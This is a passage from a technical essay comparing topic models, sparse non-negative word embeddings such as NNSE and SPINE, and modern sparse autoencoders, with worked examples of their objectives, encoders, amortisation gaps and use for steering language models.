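In the toy example, "river" and "raft" have identical vectors, but the probability of "river" given "raft" is 0.40, while the probability of "raft" given "river" is 0.15. In the human data, 38,744 word pairs had an association at least ten times stronger in one direction than in the other, and the topic model predicted the stronger direction for 79.8% of them.

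This is weaker support for topics than it seems. Simply guessing that the more frequent word is the likelier response was right for 79.4% of the pairs, and the difference was not statistically significant. Bayes' rule explains the near tie. Substituting it into the formula gives

P(w₂ | w₁) = [ Σ P(w₂ | z) · P(w₁ | z) · P(z) ] / P(w₁)

The sum in brackets is the same whichever word comes first, so the ratio between the two directions is P(w₂) / P(w₁), the ratio of the words' overall probabilities in the model. Any symmetric measure of how often two words occur together would produce the same asymmetry when divided by the cue's frequency.

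The argument from multiple meanings is stronger. People associate "asteroid" with "belt" and "belt" with "buckle", but not "asteroid" with "buckle". If words are vectors in a space, the angle between "asteroid" and "buckle" can't exceed the sum of the angles each makes with "belt". If both of those angles are 30 degrees, "asteroid" and "buckle" are at most 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of at least 0.5. In LSA, "buckle" was the 41st closest of 4,470 words to "asteroid", ahead of "tail", "impact" and "shower". A topic model can put "belt" in two topics without bringing "asteroid" and "buckle" together.

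Such intrusions are rare, however. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that the limit has no effect unless both neighbouring cosines are above about 0.70, and that LSA usually satisfies it by placing ambiguous words far from their associates. They also found that LSA's unnormalised dot products, which depend on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them, are not subject to the limit and predict associations slightly better than cosines do, with a median rank of 28.

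In the main reply, *In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics*, Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia (2011) argued that a cosine describes how memory is organised, while free association also involves choosing a response from among competitors. They modelled the choice by dividing the cosine of cue and response by the sum of the cue's cosines with its closest competitors. In one of their spaces, "baby" was the 22nd most similar word to "stork", but "stork" was the 9,279th most similar word to "baby". The cosine is the same in both directions, but "stork" has far more competitors as a response to "baby" than "baby" has as a response to "stork".

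With this rule, two simpler spatial models predicted the direction of asymmetries about as well as the topic model. LSA still did no better than chance, although Jones and colleagues suspected that tuning the rule would help. Their results therefore support spatial models in general but don't answer the original criticism of LSA. They also questioned whether free association can show that people violate the limit on distances, since a response that nobody gave may still have some similarity to the cue.

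Later embeddings had mixed results. Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, converted the dot products of word2vec and GloVe into conditional probabilities, but both models failed to reproduce the pattern in triples like "asteroid", "belt" and "buckle". LDA reproduced it, but so did plain co-occurrence counts, so passing this test does not require topics. GloVe trained on about 6 billion words matched the human asymmetries about as well as LDA trained on the small school collection (correlations of 0.48 and 0.49), and it predicted the overall strength of associations better. Rodriguez and Merlo (2020), in *Word associations and the distance properties of context-aware word embeddings*, found that BERT showed human-like violations of the distance limit, but its asymmetries did not match people's.

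Like synonym tests, association tests do not depend on the choice of axes. The sum in brackets above is a dot product between two word vectors with entries √P(z) · P(w | z), so rotating the axes would leave every association unchanged, even though the new axes would generally have negative entries and no longer be topics. Griffiths and colleagues do report one result that depends on the topics themselves, which is that words appearing in more topics tend to have more senses. But this result concerns only the number of topics a word appears in and does not test whether a reader could say what any of them is about.

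### Lists of top words as evidence

As evidence that a topic was readable, researchers usually listed its most probable words. Blei and colleagues fitted a 100-topic LDA model to 16,000 news articles and printed four of the topics, which they named "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education". They measured how well LDA predicted unseen documents, but relied on the printed examples to show that its topics were readable. The list for "Education" begins with "school", "students" and "schools", but it also includes words that don't fit, such as "Haiti" and the names of two Haitian leaders, Manigat and Namphy.

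Griffiths and colleagues showed a small selection from 1,700 topics, chosen partly to illustrate words with several meanings, and described the whole set as highly interpretable. Steyvers and Griffiths printed four of 300 topics, on drugs, colours, memory and visits to the doctor, and wrote that the others were "typically as interpretable as the ones shown here". Neither publication reported how many topics a reader could name. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues observed in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) that most papers on topic models either displayed such examples or asserted that the topics were meaningful. They instead asked people to judge the topics of pLSI, LDA and the CTM.

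## How do sparse, non-negative embeddings work?

A sparse, non-negative embedding describes a word as a weighted sum of a few directions, with no negative weights. Topic models also only add components, but this method does not require a model of how documents are generated. Researchers can therefore compute the embedding from any table of word vectors, even one whose dimensions are not interpretable. Murphy and colleagues published non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE) in 2012. Later researchers changed its input, its dictionary and the rule that keeps most weights at zero.

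### The case for a few positive properties

Murphy and colleagues based their requirements on how people describe things. When psychologists ask people to list the properties of a concrete object, the combined list usually has about 10 to 20 entries, and lists for different kinds of object overlap little. For example, antennae appear in lists for insects, and screens in lists for electronic devices. Like the description of Pittsburgh, these lists leave out what a thing lacks. An embedding modeled on them needs many dimensions to cover a whole vocabulary, but each word should use only a few of them, and never with a negative weight. SVD instead gives "pear" a small positive or negative score on several hundred dimensions, and uses the same dimensions for words of every other kind.

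The mathematics already existed in Hoyer's 2002 paper *Non-negative sparse coding*, which combined the idea that parts should add up to a whole without cancelling each other with the idea that each item should need few parts. To show why he wanted both, Hoyer made images of 3 by 3 pixels by adding up ten patterns, made up of six single bars (three rows and three columns) and four double bars. A method that only forbade negative numbers found the single bars at best, because those are enough to rebuild every image perfectly. With a penalty on the total weight, the method found all ten patterns. If every pattern has length 1, a double bar with pixels of value 1 needs a weight of √3 on each of two single bars, or 3.46 in total, but only √6 = 2.45 on a pattern of its own. The penalty therefore favours a separate direction for any combination that recurs often enough.

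### The objective

NNSE starts from a table X with one row per word and looks for two smaller tables, A and D. It minimises

Σᵢ ( ‖Xᵢ − AᵢD‖² + λ‖Aᵢ‖₁ )

subject to Aᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and ‖Dⱼ‖ ≤ 1

- D is the dictionary, with one direction per row. Aᵢ holds the weights of word i on those directions and is the word's new embedding.
- AᵢD is the rebuilt vector, so the first term is the squared error.
- ‖Aᵢ‖₁ is the L1 penalty, the sum of the word's weights. The constant λ sets its price, and Murphy and colleagues used 0.05.
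- The first condition forbids negative weights.
- The second condition limits the length of each direction. Without it, we could double every direction and halve every weight, which would leave the rebuilt vectors unchanged and cut the penalty in half. Repeating the trick would remove the penalty altogether.

Hoyer also required the dictionary and the data to be non-negative. Murphy and colleagues dropped that requirement, which let them use SVD vectors as input even though many of the entries are negative.

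### One word encoded by hand

Suppose the dictionary for the toy table has two directions of length 1, money (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and water (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71). We add a seventh word, "harbour", with the invented values 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 1.2 for "money", "pay", "water" and "boat". Its dot product is 0.14 with the money direction and 1.41 with the water direction.

Because the two directions are at right angles, we can find each weight separately. If c is the dot product and a is the weight, the part of the objective that depends on a is

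a² − 2ac + λa

Its slope, 2a − 2c + λ, is zero at a = c − λ/2. If that value is negative, the best non-negative weight is zero. The penalty therefore subtracts λ/2 from every dot product and sets any negative result to zero.

| λ | weight on money | weight on water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 1.39 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.21 |

With λ = 0.4, a money weight of 0.14 would reduce the squared error by only 0.02 but add 0.06 to the penalty. A penalty on the squared weight would instead give a = c/(1 + λ), or 0.10, which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. As a side effect, the L1 penalty shrinks the water weight too, so the rebuilt "harbour" has 0.86 for "water" and "boat" where the unpenalised version has 1.

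When directions overlap, a word can have a property and still get a weight of zero for it. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) gives the general condition for a solution. Adapted to NNSE, the condition is that a direction has a weight of zero unless its dot product with the remaining error reaches λ/2. Suppose λ = 0.4 and we add a third direction, (0, 0, 0.55, 0.83), which matches the last two entries of "harbour" exactly. The new direction gets a weight of 1.24. The dot product of the water direction with the remaining error is then 0.196, just short of the 0.2 threshold, so the weight on water falls from 1.21 to 0. Water still describes "harbour" well, but the new direction describes it slightly better.

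### Learning the dictionary

So far the dictionary was given. NNSE has to find the dictionary and the weights together, which is harder because the joint problem is not convex: it can have many solutions that no small change improves, some better than others. With either table fixed, however, the problem for the other is convex, and any such solution is the best one. Murphy and colleagues used the algorithm of Mairal and colleagues, which alternates between the two:

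1. Take a word and find its weights with the current dictionary.
2. Keep the weights fixed and adjust each direction in turn to reduce the error over all the words so far. Scale back any direction longer than 1.
3. Continue with the next word.

The algorithm keeps two running sums that contain everything the second step needs, rather than storing the weights of earlier words, so it can handle millions of items. If no item uses a direction, a common remedy is to replace that direction with a random item from the data. Mairal and colleagues proved that their algorithm settles on a dictionary that no small change improves, but neither it nor any other method they knew of is guaranteed to find the best one.

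Murphy and colleagues could have applied NNSE directly to word counts, but they ran SVD first to save computation and reduce noise. They started with two tables. One held counts of grammatical relations, such as "successful" modifying "coach", from 16 billion words of web text, and the other held counts of words in 10 million web documents. They converted both to PPMI, used SVD to compress each to 1,000 dimensions, and joined the results into an input of 35,560 words by 2,000 dimensions. NNSE therefore found new coordinates for information that SVD had already extracted.

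Murphy and colleagues tried dictionaries of 50, 300 and 1,000 dimensions. With 1,000, the average word had a nonzero weight on 51 dimensions, and the average dimension applied to about 1,800 words. With 50, the average dimension applied to about 6,400 words. They suggest that each dimension in a small dictionary has to represent several concepts at once.

### What the dimensions look like

The table lists the five strongest dimensions of "motorbike" with some of their top words. The descriptions on the right follow Murphy and colleagues.

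| weight | top words | description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | bike, mtb, bikes, harley, motorcycle | cycling and motorcycling |
| 0.35 | canoe, raft, scooter, kayak, skateboard | leisure vehicles |
| 0.15 | sedan, dealership, dealer, convertible | vehicle sales |
| 0.10 | attorney, malpractice, lawyer, litigation | accidents and lawsuits |
| 0.08 | earnhardt, speedway, indy, racing | racing |

The strongest SVD dimension for "pear" mixed "action" with "government". In NNSE, the top words in its strongest dimension are "raspberry" and "peach". Its second-strongest dimension contains plural fruit names, such as "peaches" and "apricots", and its third contains trees, such as "birch" and "fir".

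The dimensions in the table are readable, and they stand for classes of things and topics in which motorbikes come up. None stands for a property that people would list, such as having two wheels or an engine. Murphy and colleagues compared the dimensions with the output of Strudel, a system that extracts properties directly from text and describes a motorbike with words like "rider", "sidecar" and "helmet". They conceded that NNSE could not yet model how people list properties. The psychological argument therefore supports using few, positive entries more than it supports what the dimensions represent.

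### Adding brain recordings

Fyshe, Talukdar and colleagues (2014), in *Interpretable Semantic Vectors from a Joint Model of Brain- and Text-Based Meaning*, added a second source of evidence about meaning. They had recordings of brain activity from people who viewed 60 nouns, each with a line drawing. Their joint version of NNSE gives the recordings, Y, a dictionary of their own but uses the same weights for both sources:

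Σᵢ ‖Xᵢ − AᵢD⁽ᶜ⁾‖² + Σᵢ ‖Yᵢ − AᵢD⁽ᵇ⁾‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The first sum covers all the roughly 17,000 nouns in the text data, and the second covers only the 60 with brain recordings. If two of the 60 words evoke similar brain activity, the second sum favours similar weights for them. Because all words share the text dictionary, the brain data can also influence the weights of words without recordings.

Brain activity also reflects things other than meaning, such as the length of the word on the screen. Fyshe and colleagues added 11 fixed dimensions for such visual properties so that the learned dimensions would not have to account for them. The sample dimensions they print come from ordinary NNSE. For "chair", one dimension includes "chairs", "seating" and "couches", and another includes "supervisor", "coordinator" and "advisor".

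### Recoding finished vectors

Faruqui and colleagues recoded finished embeddings such as GloVe, so they didn't need the original text. Their objective has the same error term and L1 penalty as NNSE, but replaces the limit on the length of each direction with a second penalty, τ‖D‖². They also made the dictionary overcomplete. One version allows negative weights, another forbids them, and a third converts the weights to zeros and ones.

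Some of the resulting dimensions are hard to read. Subramanian and colleagues, who proposed a rival method, printed sample dimensions for a few random words. One dimension for "mathematics" had "particles", "electrons" and "beta", but another had "standardized", "broadcasting" and "motorway". They point out that Faruqui and colleagues chose their settings by performance on a word similarity task, which does not measure how readable the dimensions are.

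### Word senses as sums

Griffiths and colleagues had objected that an embedding space gives an ambiguous word a single point. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) answered that this point is a weighted sum of the points its senses would have as separate words, and that sparse coding can separate the sum into its parts.

Their argument begins with a model of text in which a vector c represents what the text is currently about. The probability of a word w with vector v is proportional to exp(c · v), so words whose vectors point in the direction of c are likely to appear. From this model, and some assumptions about how c varies, they derive that a word's vector is approximately

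v ≈ M × (average vector of the words around it)

where M is a matrix that is the same for every word. Now suppose that three quarters of the occurrences of "bank" are financial and one quarter are about rivers. The average over all its contexts is then 0.75 times the average financial context plus 0.25 times the average river context. Multiplying by a matrix preserves sums, so

v(bank) ≈ 0.75 v(financial bank) + 0.25 v(river bank)

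The two vectors on the right are the ones we would get if we labeled every occurrence of "bank" with its sense and retrained the embedding. Each weight is the share of occurrences that have the corresponding sense, so a rare sense contributes little and is hard to distinguish from noise.

To test this, Arora and colleagues replaced each pair of unrelated words with a single invented word and trained a vector for it. When they merged only a few pairs, the new vector was close to the predicted sum. When they merged 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, it was further away but still much closer than chance.

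A vector can be a sum of others in infinitely many ways, so the formula alone does not identify the senses. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by using one dictionary for all words. A direction for clothing must then help rebuild "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie". They learned about 2,000 of these directions, which they called "atoms of discourse", from 300-dimensional vectors. Instead of using an L1 penalty, they allowed each word at most five atoms, which avoids the shrinkage in the "harbour" example. With a limit of one, the method would be ordinary clustering, so sparse coding amounts to clustering in which a word can belong to several clusters.

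The five atoms for "tie" have these nearest words:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The first atom matches the garment, the second and third each cover part of the sporting sense, and the last is a mistake. Arora and colleagues report that the last atom or two are often wrong. When they varied the number of atoms per word, a higher limit often added more atoms that matched no sense. They also found that most weights were positive although the method didn't require it, probably because the subjects a word appears in explain its use better than the subjects it doesn't appear in. This supports Murphy and colleagues' decision, made on psychological grounds, to require non-negative weights.

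### An autoencoder for word vectors

All these methods solve an optimisation problem to encode each word. *SPINE*, by Subramanian and colleagues, replaces it with a single calculation. For an input vector x, the network computes

z = f(xW₁ + b₁)

x̃ = zW₂ + b₂

The first line, the encoder, produces the new embedding z, and the second, the decoder, rebuilds the input. Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. The function f turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1, so every entry of z lies between 0 and 1. Subramanian and colleagues added random noise to the input during training, which gave them sparser embeddings with similar error.

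The training loss has three parts. The reconstruction loss is the average squared error. The average sparsity loss limits how active each unit is over the whole vocabulary:

Σₕ max(0, ρₕ − ρ*)²

Here ρₕ is the average value of unit h over all words, and ρ* is the target, set to 0.15. A unit whose average is below the target adds no penalty. The target alone does not produce sparse codes, because a unit could meet it with a value of 0.15 for every word. The partial sparsity loss prevents this by adding z(1 − z) for every entry z. This term is zero when z is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when z = 0.5, so it pushes entries towards 0 or 1.

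Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty, but to get equally coherent dimensions, they had to make it so strong that the network rebuilt the vectors poorly. They also object that L1 depends only on total activation. Suppose there are two units, and each word fully activates exactly one of them. The L1 penalty is the same whether each unit is active for half the words or one unit is active for all of them, even though a unit that is active for every word gives a reader no information. With a target of 0.5, the average sparsity loss is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

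With 1,000 units, a target of 0.15 permits an average of 150 fully active units per word, about three times as many as the average word had in the largest NNSE model. Even so, the strongest units for a word often have a clear subject. For "internet", one unit has "hacker", "spam" and "cyber", another has "browser", "app" and "downloads", and a third has "cellular", "subscriber" and "broadband".

### A dictionary of real words

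With a learned dictionary, someone still has to name each dimension by looking at its top words. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, avoided this step by using the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words as the dictionary, so every direction already has a label. To choose them, he took nouns, verbs and adjectives from the 30,000 most frequent words and repeatedly picked one that was similar to many words but not to those already in the dictionary.

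In early experiments, grammatical information ended up scattered over many of these directions. Templeton therefore built 11 additional vectors for properties such as part of speech, capitalisation and past tense. He removed these components from each word first, then encoded what was left with an L1 penalty. On average, a word has 20 nonzero weights. Without the grammatical terms, one equation begins

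carbon = 0.79 nitrogen + 0.30 fossil + 0.13 wood + 0.11 global + 0.10 atoms + …

The grammatical terms are less convincing. "Carbon" has a weight of −0.21 on the vector for nouns, even though it is a noun. Templeton concedes that he did not fully separate grammar from meaning.

Templeton also allowed negative weights. His equation for "Churchill" has sensible positive terms, including "wartime", "quotation" and "statesman", but also −0.14 for "astronomer". That Churchill was not an astronomer is the kind of fact Murphy and colleagues wanted to exclude. Ready-made labels don't always describe their dimensions, either. The top words on the dimension labelled "shall" are "henceforth", "herein" and "hereafter", so it seems to stand for a formal, old-fashioned tone. Templeton also notes that two similar dense vectors can have very different sparse codes. This can happen when, as in the "harbour"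 example, a small difference in fit decides which of two overlapping directions gets all the weight.

### From words to activations

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the method to the activations of BERT, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation, instead of to word embeddings. They used non-negative weights and an L1 penalty with λ = 0.27, and alternated as usual between updating the weights and the dictionary. They reduced each token's influence according to its frequency so that common words like "the" wouldn't dominate the training.

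They learned one dictionary for all layers. Each layer of BERT adds its output to what it receives, so they expected directions from early layers to persist in later ones. A shared dictionary lets us follow a direction through the network. For example, one direction is active on the word "left". At the input, its strongest examples mix several senses, including the left hand and people who left. By layer 4, all of them are forms of the verb meaning "depart". The dictionary therefore shows where in the network BERT uses context to separate the senses.

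Other directions respond to patterns that have no single word in common. One is active on measurements followed by a conversion, as in "56 inches (140 cm)". Another, which Yun and colleagues label "consecutive adjectives", has a weight of 9.5 in a review that calls an album's songs "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". They tested the label by changing the sentence. The weight was 9.2 with different words of praise, 8.2 with negative adjectives, 6.2 with neutral words, and 0 for an unrelated sentence. The label is roughly right but probably incomplete, because the direction responds more strongly to adjectives that express an opinion.

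For some directions in the upper layers, even the surrounding phrase is not enough to explain the response. Yun and colleagues masked random words in the text and measured how each direction's weight changed, to find which words it depended on. One direction responds to repetition of any kind. Its strongest examples include a passage that contains the song title "Can't Get You Out of My Head" twice and another that repeats a phrase about classes of airline passenger. A dimension of a word embedding is usually presented as a list of its top words, but such a list would not reveal the repetition in these passages.

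## Is a sparse autoencoder a new method?

A sparse autoencoder minimises almost the same objective as NNSE did in 2012, and autoencoders for word vectors existed by 2017. What researchers apply the method to is new, and so are the tests that this makes possible.

### The two objectives side by side

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard version, which follows Bricken and colleagues. For an activation x, the network computes

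z = ReLU((x − b)E + c)

x̂ = zD + b

The function ReLU turns negative values into zero. E is the encoder matrix, D is the dictionary with one direction per row, and b and c are offsets, or biases. Training adjusts all four to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The table compares this with NNSE, using the same letters for both.

| | NNSE | L1 sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| error | ‖x − zD‖² | ‖x − zD − b‖² |
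| penalty | λ‖z‖₁ | λ‖z‖₁ |
| no negative weights | by constraint | because of ReLU |
| length of each direction | at most 1 | exactly 1 |
| how to find z | a separate minimisation for each item | one calculation with E, b and c |

The difference in length has no practical effect. A direction shorter than 1 needs a larger weight, which increases the penalty, so minimising the NNSE objective gives every direction in use a length of 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* leaves the lengths free but multiplies each weight in the penalty by the length of its direction, so lengthening a direction to shrink its weight doesn't lower the penalty.

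The reconstruction starts from the bias b instead of zero, so the dictionary only has to represent how an activation differs from b. ICA similarly begins by subtracting the average. If b is zero and z can take any non-negative value, the two problems are the same.

The main remaining difference is the encoder, and *SPINE* already had one in 2017, with biases and the same two-line form. *SPINE* differed from modern sparse autoencoders mainly in its sparsity losses. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) credit the sparse autoencoder itself to 2011 lecture notes by Andrew Ng and colleagues.

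### What a one-pass encoder can miss

Sometimes a single pass gives the best possible code. In the "harbour" example, the two directions were at right angles, and the best weight for each was the dot product minus λ/2, or zero if that was negative. An encoder with the same two directions and a bias of −λ/2 computes exactly these weights. But a 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, so the directions of an overcomplete dictionary can't all be at right angles.

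Take a dictionary with three directions in two dimensions:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1)
- d₃ = (0.71, 0.71)

The third direction represents a frequent combination of the other two, like the double bars in Hoyer's images. Ignoring the slight shrinkage from the penalty, the best code for the vector (1, 1) is (0, 0, 1.41). It uses one latent and a total weight of 1.41, while (1, 1, 0) uses two latents and a total weight of 2.

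An encoder that only takes dot products encodes (1, 1) as (1, 1, 1.41), which rebuilds (2, 2), twice the original vector. Training would improve on this, but no choice of weights and biases can produce the best code in every case. The vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) lie along the first two directions and should leave the third latent at zero, so its value before ReLU must be zero or negative for both. That value is a linear function of the vector plus a constant, and (1, 1) is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the value for (1, 1) is the average of the values for those two vectors. It must also be zero or negative, which leaves the third latent inactive on the vector it fits best.

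Statisticians call the shortfall between such a code and the best one the amortisation gap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder with one linear step and one nonlinear step cannot avoid this gap if the dictionary is overcomplete and two or more directions can be active at once, even when the codes are sparse enough for a slower method to recover them. In simulations with 16 sources in 8 dimensions, three of them active, they compared the standard encoder with sparse coding, which solves for each code separately. Sparse coding matched the true codes over 10% better and the true directions about 10% better, so a weak encoder can harm the dictionary as well as the codes.

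Bricken and colleagues knowingly chose the weaker method after trying several classic ones. They wanted to train on billions of activations, which is easy with one pass per activation. They also worried that an iterative method might be too strong and recover features that the language model cannot access. The model's layers consist of linear steps and simple nonlinear steps, so an encoder built from the same kinds of steps should recover roughly the features those layers can access. O'Neill and colleagues consider such an encoder too restrictive, because activations in a deep model result from many such layers.

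O'Neill and colleagues trained three encoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents. For 500 latents from each, GPT-4o wrote explanations and then used them to predict which passages would activate the latent. An encoder with an extra hidden layer had a median F1 score (which penalises both false alarms and misses) of 0.83, while the standard encoder and iterative sparse coding both scored around 0.6. O'Neill and colleagues attribute sparse coding's low score to suboptimal training. The larger encoder's score shows that a stronger encoder can produce latents that are easier to explain. It does not address the worry of Bricken and colleagues, because a latent can be easy to explain even if the language model does not use it.

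### From a penalty to a fixed number of latents

Later versions mostly change how the autoencoder achieves sparsity. As the "harbour" example showed, the L1 penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe that an encoder both detects which latents are active and estimates how strongly, and that only detection needs a penalty. Their gated autoencoder separates these tasks, and it needed about half as many active latents as the standard version for similar accuracy. With the weight sharing they use, its encoder is equivalent to one that uses JumpReLU, a function that leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

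The TopK autoencoder has no penalty at all:

z = TopK((x − b)E + c)

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises only the squared error. Makhzani and Frey proposed this in 2013, and Gao and colleagues used it in 2024 to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. Arora and colleagues imposed the same kind of constraint, without an encoder, by limiting each word to five atoms.

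TopK can also fix the example above. With k = 1, the dot products (1, 1, 1.41) become (0, 0, 1.41), which is the best code. The vector (2, 0) has the dot products (2, 0, 1.41), which correctly become (2, 0, 0). TopK works here because it compares the latents with one another, whereas ReLU treats each one separately. But this doesn't remove the overlap between directions. With k = 2, the same encoder would keep 1.41 and one of the 1s for the vector (1, 1), and rebuild it as (2, 1) or (1, 2).

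### Deriving the loss from a topic model

Girrbach and Akata arrive at the autoencoder's loss from another direction. They change LDA so that it generates an embedding of a document instead of the document's words. Their continuous topic model has four steps:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA.
2. Draw the number of contributions from a Poisson distribution with mean ρ.
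3. For each contribution, draw a topic according to θ, a direction near that topic's own direction, and a strength from a Gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers only.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength, add everything up, and add Gaussian noise. The result is the embedding x.

A contribution takes the place of a word in LDA. The derivation then makes three assumptions:

- **Many small contributions.** The mean number ρ grows without limit while the shape parameter of the Gamma distribution shrinks towards zero. Their product approaches a constant κ, so the total strength stays finite.
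- **Concentrated directions.** All contributions from topic k point in exactly the same direction, dₖ.
- **Independence.** Once θ is known, the total strength of one topic gives no information about the total strength of another.

Let aₖ be the total strength of topic k. Because the directions are concentrated, the contributions from each topic add up along a single line, and

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + noise = aD + noise

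This is a sparse autoencoder's decoder without the bias. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the negative log probability of x given a is ‖x − aD‖² / 2σ² plus a constant. This explains the squared error in the autoencoder's loss.

The penalty comes from the prior on a. Girrbach and Akata write a = sθ, where s is the total strength over all topics. Under the first and third assumptions, s follows a Gamma distribution with shape κ and some rate r. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the prior is

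r s + (1 − κ) log s + Σₖ (1 − αₖ) log θₖ

where the αₖ are the settings of the Dirichlet distribution. If κ and every αₖ equal 1, both logarithms disappear and only r s is left. No strength is negative, so s is simply the sum of the weights, ‖a‖₁. By Bayes' rule, the most probable a for a given embedding minimises

‖x − aD‖² / 2σ² + r‖a‖₁

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the loss from the table, with λ = 2σ²r. The noisier the embeddings, the stronger the penalty should be. For TopK, Girrbach and Akata replace the first assumption with a fixed number of active topics. Finding the exact solution would require searching all possible sets of topics, so the encoder approximates it by picking one set directly.

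The derivation is weak because two of its steps need different values of κ. Writing a = sθ means that the topics' actual shares of the total strength equal the proportions θ, which is approximately true only when κ is large, but the penalty reduces to L1 only when κ = 1. Suppose there are two topics and θ is an even split. The standard deviation of the first topic's actual share is 5 percentage points when κ = 100 and 35 points when κ = 1. When κ = 1, one topic also accounts for more than nine tenths of the total strength in 41% of documents.

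The loss can also be derived without assuming a topic model. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) treats the penalty as a prior on the weights, following an argument that Bruno Olshausen and David Field made for sparse coding in 1997. If each weight independently follows an exponential distribution with rate r, the negative logarithm of its probability is r aₖ plus a constant, and the sum over all weights is r‖a‖₁ plus a constant. A topic model is therefore one possible derivation of the loss, and it applies equally well to NNSE.

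### Are latents themes or directions for steering?

Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are themes that combine to explain an embedding, and may be less suited to controlling a model one latent at a time. Their three assumptions describe how an embedding comes about, but not what a model does with it or what happens when someone changes it.

The assumption of concentrated directions even suggests that steering should work. If x = aD, then adding a multiple of dₖ gives the embedding of a document with more of topic k. This is how researchers usually steer with a sparse autoencoder. They clamp latent j, which means replacing its value zⱼ with a chosen value v, and add back the part of x that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. The new activation is

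x + (v − zⱼ)dⱼ

If the rest of the model reads the topic from this direction, its output should move towards the topic.

The idea that latents are themes comes more from the data than from the mathematics. Girrbach and Akata trained their autoencoders on embeddings of whole documents and images, so each vector summarised an entire item. Autoencoders trained on token activations often find something narrower. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python code, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. "Errors in code" is a good description of when the latent is active, but it isn't a theme in the sense of a document's subject.

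Whether latents are independent matters more for steering. If several latents have similar directions and act together, changing only one may produce just part of the intended effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering improved across several models and tasks when similar latents were added to those a standard method had selected. This supports caution about relying on single latents, but it also means that the latents' directions are useful for steering.

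The best-known evidence for steering with one latent comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. When the researchers clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge. But they picked their examples from millions of latents, so the demonstrations don't show how well a typical latent steers the model.

Results were much less favourable on AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025. A language model rates each steered text on whether it is fluent, follows the instruction, and includes the intended concept. Sparse autoencoders did worse than several simple methods, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

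Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poor labels explain much of this result. They labelled latents in Gemma 2 9B by matching them to the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each site and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On several sites, the results came close to those of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, though prompting was still better. Randomly chosen latents with their public labels did about as badly as in the original benchmark. The improvement therefore shows that some latents are good for steering, but not that most are. It also suggests that a latent can represent a theme and still be useful for steering, since tags such as "baseball" are themes.

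Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, deliberately combine the two uses. They count how often each latent is strongly active in a document, then fit LDA to these counts, with latents in place of words. They turn each topic, a weighted list of latents, into a single steering vector. They report that these vectors steer a language model towards a topic without reducing the quality of the text. Girrbach and Akata may be right that a single latent is often poor for steering, but a theme made of many latents can work well.

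### New material, new scale

NNSE gave each word a single vector, whereas sparse autoencoders describe tokens in context. Yun and colleagues had already made this change in 2021 by applying ordinary sparse coding to BERT. The old objective suits tokens in context less well because its penalty treats every item separately. That is reasonable for a vocabulary, which has no order, but each token in a text depends on those before it.

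Lubana and colleagues show that the usual loss implies a prior in which the codes of neighbouring tokens are independent and about equally sparse throughout a text. But in the two language models they examined, the preceding 500 tokens predicted up to 80% of the variance in an activation, and activations later in a text took more dimensions to describe. They propose splitting each activation into a part that the context predicts and a sparse part that is new.

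The same problem arises with images, where a vision model computes one activation for each small patch. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) found that standard autoencoders often leave holes in the middle of an object or explain adjacent patches of it with different latents. They split each code into a part that should agree with neighbouring patches and a part for local detail. On simulated data, this improved recovery of the known concepts in 288 of 300 settings, but on a real vision model it reconstructed fine detail less accurately.

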